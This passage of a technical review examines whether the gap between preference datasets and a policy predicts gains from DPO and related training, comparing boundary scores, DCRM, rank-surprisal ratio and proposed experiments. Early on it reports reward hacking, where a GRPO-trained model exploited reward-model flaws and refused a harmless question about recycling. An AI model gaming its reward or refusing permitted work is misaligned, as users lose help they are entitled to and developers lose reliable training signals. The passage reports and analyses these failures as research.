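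GRPO did worse than DPO on every test of the smaller model and almost destroyed that model's ability to follow instructions. Results on the 7B model were mixed, because GRPO had a lower (better) attack success rate on SALAD. Comparing the off-policy and on-policy versions of the same loss is more informative. Haldar and colleagues did this for six divergences on each model, and the off-policy version had the higher overall robustness score in all twelve cases.

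They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model. In their example, the 1.5B model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a person's carbon footprint. Indiscriminate refusal can't fully explain the result, however, because a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate near zero, and this model's rate was above 96% on both tests. The most likely problem is that the reward model was unreliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sampling from the policy, because the off-policy methods had direct examples of refusals, while the on-policy methods had only the reward model's scores. When Wang and colleagues used a reward model to label a model's own responses once, before training, they got their safest models.

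Training on a fixed set of the model's own responses can also fail. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model refuse harmful requests, including an on-policy one. In one attempt, the training reward margin reached a perfect 1.0 while the model's responses didn't change. They then switched to supervised fine-tuning on safety examples. They tested the final model on 218 harmful requests not seen in training, and the 95% confidence interval for its safety rate had a lower bound of 94.1%.

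## Does a measured gap predict the gain from training?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly. A short literature search, in several wordings, found no study that runs a C2ST or computes MMD between preference datasets and a policy and checks whether the scores predict the gains from DPO or RLHF. Researchers have tested other quantities that a developer can compute before training, and some predict the result fairly well. But the ones tested for DPO measure response quality or the difference between the two responses in a pair, not their distance from the policy.

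The measures from earlier sections don't show whether a gap predicts the gain from training either. Separability and Implicit Preference Strength both compare chosen responses with rejected ones. *InCo-DPO* recorded how probable its data was under the policy, but only for a few sources, which also differed in quality.

### When a policy's own responses work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice ...?*, come closest to testing a forecast for DPO. They trained each policy with two rounds of DPO. Each round used either UltraFeedback's responses or two fresh samples from the policy itself for each UltraFeedback prompt. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled every pair of both kinds.

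Each model therefore has three starting points: before any DPO, after a round on UltraFeedback, and after a round on its own responses. The table shows how many points each kind of data added to the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from each starting point. The boundary score is meant to forecast these gains. The next column gives the share of comparisons in which the policy assigned a higher probability to its own response than to UltraFeedback's.

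| Starting point | Win rate at start | Boundary score | Own response more probable | Gain from UltraFeedback | Gain from own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 0.62 | 91.1% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| – after UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 0.66 | 94.0% | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| – after own responses | 34.0 | 0.69 | 91.1% | +2.3 | +10.5 |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT only) | 8.1 | 0.40 | 88.8% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
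| – after UltraFeedback | 20.8 | 0.66 | 89.6% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| – after own responses | 13.7 | 0.58 | 96.5% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 0.23 | 87.0% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| – after UltraFeedback | 6.0 | 0.25 | 84.3% | +0.5 | −1.1 |
| – after own responses | 4.2 | 0.23 | 85.9% | +1.5 | +1.3 |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback, while Zephyr gained 0.4 times as much. But after a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained four times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback.

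Sun, Li and colleagues explain this by dividing alignment into two stages. In the first stage, a policy rarely writes good responses, so it learns little by comparing its own attempts and needs varied data from elsewhere. In the second stage, it can write good responses, and high-quality data helps it more. The boundary score is meant to help a developer identify which stage a policy is in.

### The boundary score compares quality

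The procedure is simple:

1. Take a set of prompts from the dataset, with both of the dataset's responses to each. The researchers used 2,000 prompts.
2. Sample two responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Have the preference model compare each policy response with each dataset response, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
4. Calculate the share of comparisons that the policy's responses win. This is the boundary score.
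5. Train on the policy's own responses if the score is above 0.5, and on the dataset's otherwise.

The paper's caption puts the dataset's wins in the numerator, but the algorithm and results make sense only with the policy's wins there. The researchers estimate that the measurement takes about 3% as much compute as one epoch of DPO on the full dataset.

This rule picked the better source at 14 of 15 starting points under DPO. Eight of those 14 are in the table, and the other six come from Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, for which UltraFeedback was always better. The one miss was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. With SLiC-HF, a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once the chosen response is far enough ahead, the rule was right at 8 of 9. The miss there was Llama-3, whose win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after a second round on its own responses.

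The record is less impressive than it sounds, because always choosing UltraFeedback would have been right at 11 of the 15 starting points. The starting points also come from only five models and one dataset, and some of the differences are tiny. Pythia's results with the two sources never differed by more than 0.6 points, and the standard error of such a difference on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts is about 0.7.

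A simpler rule, a cutoff on the policy's starting win rate, does better on the same data. The starting win rate was at least 20.8% wherever the policy's own responses worked better and at most 13.7% everywhere else, so any cutoff between those two numbers gets all 15 starting points right. That cutoff is chosen in hindsight, whereas the boundary score's cutoff of 0.5 comes with the method, so this doesn't show that the starting win rate is a better forecast. It does suggest that the boundary score works by detecting whether the policy already writes well.

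The derivation leads to the same conclusion. Sun, Li and colleagues define an ideal distribution $\pi_G$ whose probabilities reproduce the preference model's judgements:

$$p^*(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y \mid x) - \log \pi_G(y' \mid x)\big)$$

The question is whether the policy or the dataset's source is closer to $\pi_G$. Neither distance can be computed, so the comparison uses consistency instead, meaning how often a distribution gives the higher probability to the response that the preference model prefers. Consistency is not a distance, because two very different distributions can both be perfectly consistent. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 put three responses in the same order as 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

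They then assume that the policy and the dataset's source barely overlap, so that each always gives its own responses the higher probability. Under this assumption, the policy is consistent with the preference model exactly when the preference model prefers the policy's response. The policy's consistency is therefore its win rate, which doesn't depend on the probabilities it assigns. A dataset sampled from the policy itself would score 0.5, and so would one from a completely different model that writes equally well. The score can't measure the off-policy gap because it rests on the assumption that the gap is large.

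### A crude measure of distance in the same experiment

The researchers checked that assumption by computing the shares in the fourth column of the table. These shares are informative about distance because they amount to a two-sample test whose only feature is the policy's log-probability. If the share is $a$, total variation is at least $1 - \sqrt{2(1-a)}$, which is 0.53 for a share of 88.8% and 0.74 for 96.5%. The policy's samples came from a temperature of 0.7 with unlikely tokens excluded, which raises the shares somewhat.

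A high share mostly went with a larger gain from training on the policy's own responses, as expected if distance makes a dataset less useful. A cutoff of 89% would have picked the better source at eight of these nine starting points, as many as the boundary score did.

This is weak evidence, though. The cutoff depends on the difference between 88.8% and 89.6% for Zephyr, which is small enough to be chance. The other high shares are for Llama-3, which also wrote the best responses of the three, so the effects of distance and quality can't be separated. The policy with the largest gap, 96.5%, learned more from UltraFeedback than from its own responses.

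### Two off-policy datasets, opposite results

A control experiment shows that the label "off-policy" predicts little about the gain from training. The researchers trained Zephyr on a third kind of pair, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses and PairRM chose between them. The table shows the gains in length-controlled win rate.

| Who wrote the responses | Gain from the SFT model | Gain after a round on UltraFeedback |
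|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback's pool of models | +12.7 | +3.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +5.4 | +8.6 |
| Zephyr itself | +5.6 | +12.5 |

UltraFeedback and the Llama-3 data are both off-policy for Zephyr. UltraFeedback raised the win rate more than twice as much as Zephyr's own data did in the first round, but only about a third as much in the second. The Llama-3 data gave results closer to those from Zephyr's own data. Without the correction for length, these two data sets gave nearly the same win rate after the second round, at 37.0% and 36.9%.

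Response quality doesn't explain the first-round results either. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama-3 response to UltraFeedback's chosen one 59% of the time, yet the Llama-3 data gave the smaller gain. PairRM's comparisons also suggest Llama-3 wrote better responses than Zephyr, since Llama-3 won 62% of its comparisons with UltraFeedback and Zephyr won 40%. But Zephyr gained no more from Llama-3's responses than from its own.

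Sun, Li and colleagues attribute UltraFeedback's early advantage to diversity. They measure diversity by the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which varied much more for UltraFeedback than for the other two datasets. This difference is calculated within each pair, so it doesn't measure variety across the dataset. Because UltraFeedback's pairs usually come from two different models, its advantage may have come from sharper contrasts between chosen and rejected responses. Length may also have contributed, since Zephyr's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 824 characters before DPO, 1,903 after a round on UltraFeedback, and 1,278 after a round on its own responses.

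The researchers didn't measure how far each dataset was from Zephyr. UltraFeedback may have been farther away than the Llama-3 data, or nearer.

### DCRM: differences within pairs

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, tested a forecast that uses only differences within pairs. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

$$\mathrm{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected one's, $e_\Delta$ is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. The numerator stands for the differences a developer wants the policy to learn, and the denominator for all the differences there are. With a reward margin of 1, a pair that is 40 edits and 10 units of log-probability apart scores 0.0045. If both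 distances were ten times as large, the score would be about a tenth of that.

They trained three small policies with DPO on UltraFeedback's prompts, using responses from various models. In most of the datasets, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. In the last two rows of the table, two different models wrote the responses, and the chosen response was either the one ArmoRM scored higher or always the stronger model's. Each cell gives DCRM in the paper's units, followed by the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval after training.

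| Source of responses | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Gemma-2B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| The policy itself | 4.5; 22.4% | 7.5; 22.8% | 11.1; 27.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 1.8; 19.6% | 3.8; 27.8% | 3.1; 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.9; 15.9% | 3.2; 24.6% | 2.9; 25.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.6; 15.5% | 1.7; 19.4% | 1.5; 23.0% |
| Two models, ArmoRM's choice | 1.1; 14.1% | 1.2; 20.0% | 1.1; 22.4% |
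| Two models, stronger one chosen | 0.4; 13.3% | 0.4; 17.8% | 0.3; 16.8% |

(The paper's main table gives 10.3% instead of 17.8% for LLaMA-3.2 in the last row, apparently copied from a different run.)

DCRM correctly ranks all six datasets by gain from training for Gemma-2B. For LLaMA-3.2, however, training on LLaMA-3-8B's responses produced a win rate five points higher than training on the policy's own, even though the policy's own had twice the DCRM. This is likely because LLaMA-3-8B is a much larger model and its responses are better. DCRM accounts for how much better one response in a pair is than the other, but not for how good the two responses are.

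Across all their runs, Huang and Goyal report these correlations with the gain on AlpacaEval:

| Quantity | Correlation with gain |
|---|---|
| DCRM | 0.59 |
| Difference in log-probability | −0.55 |
| Edit distance | −0.51 |
| Reward margin | 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in gains. It is barely stronger than the correlation for the log-probability difference alone, and it falls to 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. Some of the runs also used datasets that the researchers built by using DCRM or its components to select pairs.

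These correlations don't separate contrast from distance. A policy's own responses had the highest DCRM for all three policies, so part of the correlation could come from the data being on-policy. A second experiment controls for this better by keeping the sources and the pool of responses the same. For each prompt, the researchers picked the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the largest reward margin. The win rate rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.05 to 3.8 points. Most of the increases are within the sampling error, but nine out of nine is unlikely to be luck. So the choice of pairs affects the gain even when the same models write the responses.

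The reward margin still matters. Choosing the most similar pairs and ignoring the margin gave LLaMA-2 a win rate of 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full score.

*Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related quantity, "preference perplexity", to choose which prompts get new responses. It is the policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus its log-probability for the chosen one. Selecting prompts this way cut the computation for online training by a factor of three without reducing accuracy.

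The theory behind it is weaker. They argue that pairs with a higher preference perplexity produce larger gradients, but the gradient depends on how fast the log-probabilities change, not on how far apart they are. If each response is a single token, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is +1 for one token and −1 for the other, whatever their probabilities. Preference perplexity is also the preference margin with its sign reversed, so it shares the margin's flaw as a measure of distance.

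### In supervised fine-tuning, moderate distance works best

The best forecasts that depend on the policy come from work on supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rejected responses. For *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write step-by-step solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. They fine-tuned five base models on each set of solutions, repeated everything three times with new solutions, and tested the fine-tuned models on four mathematics benchmarks.

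The strongest models didn't produce the best training data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47% after training on solutions from the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, and 52% after training on solutions from Qwen3-8B, which scores nine points lower than DeepSeek-R1 on the same benchmarks.

The researchers forecast the results with the rank-surprisal ratio (RSR). A token's surprisal is minus its log-probability under the model to be trained, and its rank is its position when the model's possible next tokens are sorted from most to least probable. RSR is the sum of the ranks divided by the sum of the surprisals, and lower is better:

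| Token | Probability | Rank | Surprisal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model would have written anyway | 90% | 1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |
| A plausible alternative | 10% | 2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Something foreign to the model | 1% | 50 | 4.6 | 10.9 |

A low ratio therefore picks out text that the model wouldn't usually write but finds plausible. Averaged over the five models, RSR had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the results of training, while surprisal or rank alone reached at most 0.59. The paper's figures for six of the teachers, with Qwen2.5-7B as the student, show why surprisal does poorly:

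| Who wrote the solutions | Average surprisal | RSR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 0.55 | 3.09 | 47.6% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.60 | 3.08 | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.65 | 2.89 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.77 | 2.95 | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 3.00 | 47.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 3.83 | 42.7% |

Accuracy rises and then falls as the text becomes less familiar. If preference data followed the same pattern, a straight-line forecast based on distance would miss it, and a small gap wouldn't always be better than a moderate one. But preference data may well behave differently, because DPO also learns from the rejected response and can cancel out features that both responses share.

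Forecasts can be very accurate when the predictor is trained on enough runs. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times and trained a predictor on 24 features of each run. Some features described the dataset, including its perplexity and the difference between its word frequencies and those of pretraining text. Others came from a trial run of 100 training steps. On 370 unseen runs, 95% of the forecasts were within three points of the actual MMLU score. A developer deciding whether to measure a gap could therefore also consider a short trial run, which reflects the combined effect of distance, quality and other factors.

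### Varying distance and nothing else

A decisive study would need to test whether distance changes the gain when everything else stays the same, and whether a measured gap improves a forecast for ordinary datasets, where distance and other factors vary together.

Public datasets can't show whether the gap itself affects the gain from training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which tests reward models across preference datasets, notes that it can't attribute its results to any one factor because prompts, response sources and labelling rules all differ between datasets. Matrenok and colleagues deliberately varied the data source, but they treated it as a setting to tune for each algorithm and didn't measure its distance from the policy.

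Researchers could instead build sources at graded distances. They would start with two policies of similar quality, A and B, and fine-tune a copy of A on B's responses. They would then make five versions of the copy by applying 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the learned update. Modarres and colleagues used the same technique to produce models that were increasingly easy to tell apart. Each version would respond to the same prompts. As the applied share grows, the responses should move away from A and towards B, and the researchers would check this with a C2ST or MMD on samples from both policies. With every model's weights available, they could also estimate KL divergence directly and see which test tracks it best.

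Both policies then train on all five datasets. If distance matters, A should gain most from the datasets near A, and B from those near B. Differences in dataset quality can't easily produce this result, because a better dataset should help both policies.

Huang and Goyal's results allow a rough version of this calculation. Data from LLaMA-3-8B beat data from Gemma-2-9B by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval when the policy was LLaMA-3.2-1B, but by only 0.4 points when it was Gemma-2B. Half the difference, 1.4 points, estimates how much a policy gains when the data comes from its own family. The estimates from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are also positive. But nobody measured the distances between the data and the policies, and with a standard error of about 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and a single training run behind each number, the result is consistent with either a useful effect or no effect.

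Quality and contrast would still need to match across versions. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen response mattered more than the size of the gap between the two responses, so matching the average quality of a dataset isn't enough. The researchers could sample 32 responses per prompt from each version, then select pairs so that the chosen responses have about the same quality and length in every version, and so do the rejected responses. The same version should write both responses in a pair, so that the policy can't learn to recognize a source.

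Responses selected for equal reward model scores can still differ in quality. If one version writes worse responses on average, those that reach a given score are more likely to have been overrated by the reward model, so their true quality will be lower. Math problems with checkable answers partly avoid this, since every chosen answer can be correct and every rejected one wrong. For other tasks, a judge not used in the selection should confirm that the quality matches. Selection also changes the distribution of responses, so the gap has to be measured again on the final pairs.

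To test coverage separately, the researchers could replace a tenth of the most distant dataset with pairs that the policy wrote, matched in the same way. Total variation can fall by at most about 0.1, but the coverage ratio drops to roughly 10, however large it was before. A big improvement from such a small replacement would suggest that coverage matters more than distance.

### How many policies, and which gains

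One pair of policies wouldn't be enough. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments ...* (2025) crossed ten base models with ten datasets and found that a dataset's effect depended heavily on the model. Six pairs of policies, with five datasets per policy, make 60 combinations, or 180 runs with three repeats. Luo and colleagues estimate about 30 GPU-hours for ten of their fine-tuning runs. At that rate, the study would take about 540 GPU-hours, though DPO needs more compute per run and sampling the responses would add to the total.

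Repeating the training runs matters less than the number of policies and test prompts. In Shi, Zhou and Du's experiments with online DPO, win rates varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points between three training seeds, while a success rate of 30% on 2,000 test prompts has a standard error of 1 point. A comparison of only the nearest and farthest datasets would then estimate the effect of distance to within about 1 point with one pair of policies, and to within about 0.4 points with six pairs combined. That is precise enough to detect an effect as large as the LLaMA and Gemma results suggest.

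The study should measure gains by how the policy's responses to new prompts change, such as whether it answers more questions correctly, or refuses more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Training loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly are inadequate measures because both can improve while the responses don't. Some datasets also move a policy further than others, so the study should compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence from the starting policy and do this for more than one value of $\beta$.

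### Does the gap add anything to a quality score?

For the question about forecasting, the researchers would train many policies on ordinary public datasets and fit a simple model:

$$\text{gain}_{ij} = a + b\,Q_{ij} + c\,S_j + d\,G_{ij} + \text{error}$$

Here $Q_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons that dataset $j$'s responses win against policy $i$'s, as in the boundary score. $S_j$ is the average difference in reward between chosen and rejected responses, and $G_{ij}$ is the off-policy gap. A full version would add length, dataset size, the policy's starting score and a squared term for the gap, in case moderate gaps work best. The coefficient $d$ shows whether the gap helps predict the gain from training beyond what the other quantities predict.

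The policies must be different enough for $G$ to vary. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on five public preference datasets with identical settings. The datasets' average gains came out in almost the same order for both:

| Preference dataset | Gain for Llama | Gain for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | +3.9 | +3.0 |
| ORPO | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| HelpSteer | +0.4 | +0.5 |
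| Code-Preference-Pairs | +0.1 | +1.6 |

Ranking the datasets without considering the policy would have predicted the gains well here. But both policies had first been fine-tuned on the same data, which probably made their responses more alike, so their distances to each dataset may also have been similar. The study needs policies that differ in which datasets are close to them.

The test should use policies and datasets that weren't used to fit the model. Runs that share a policy or a dataset resemble each other, so holding out random runs would make the forecast look better than it is. The researchers would fit the model with and without $G$, forecast the gains for the held-out policies and datasets, and compare the errors. They should also compare both versions with a forecast from a 100-step trial run. If adding the gap doesn't reduce the errors, a developer has little reason to measure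 it before training, even if the controlled experiment finds that distance affects the gain.
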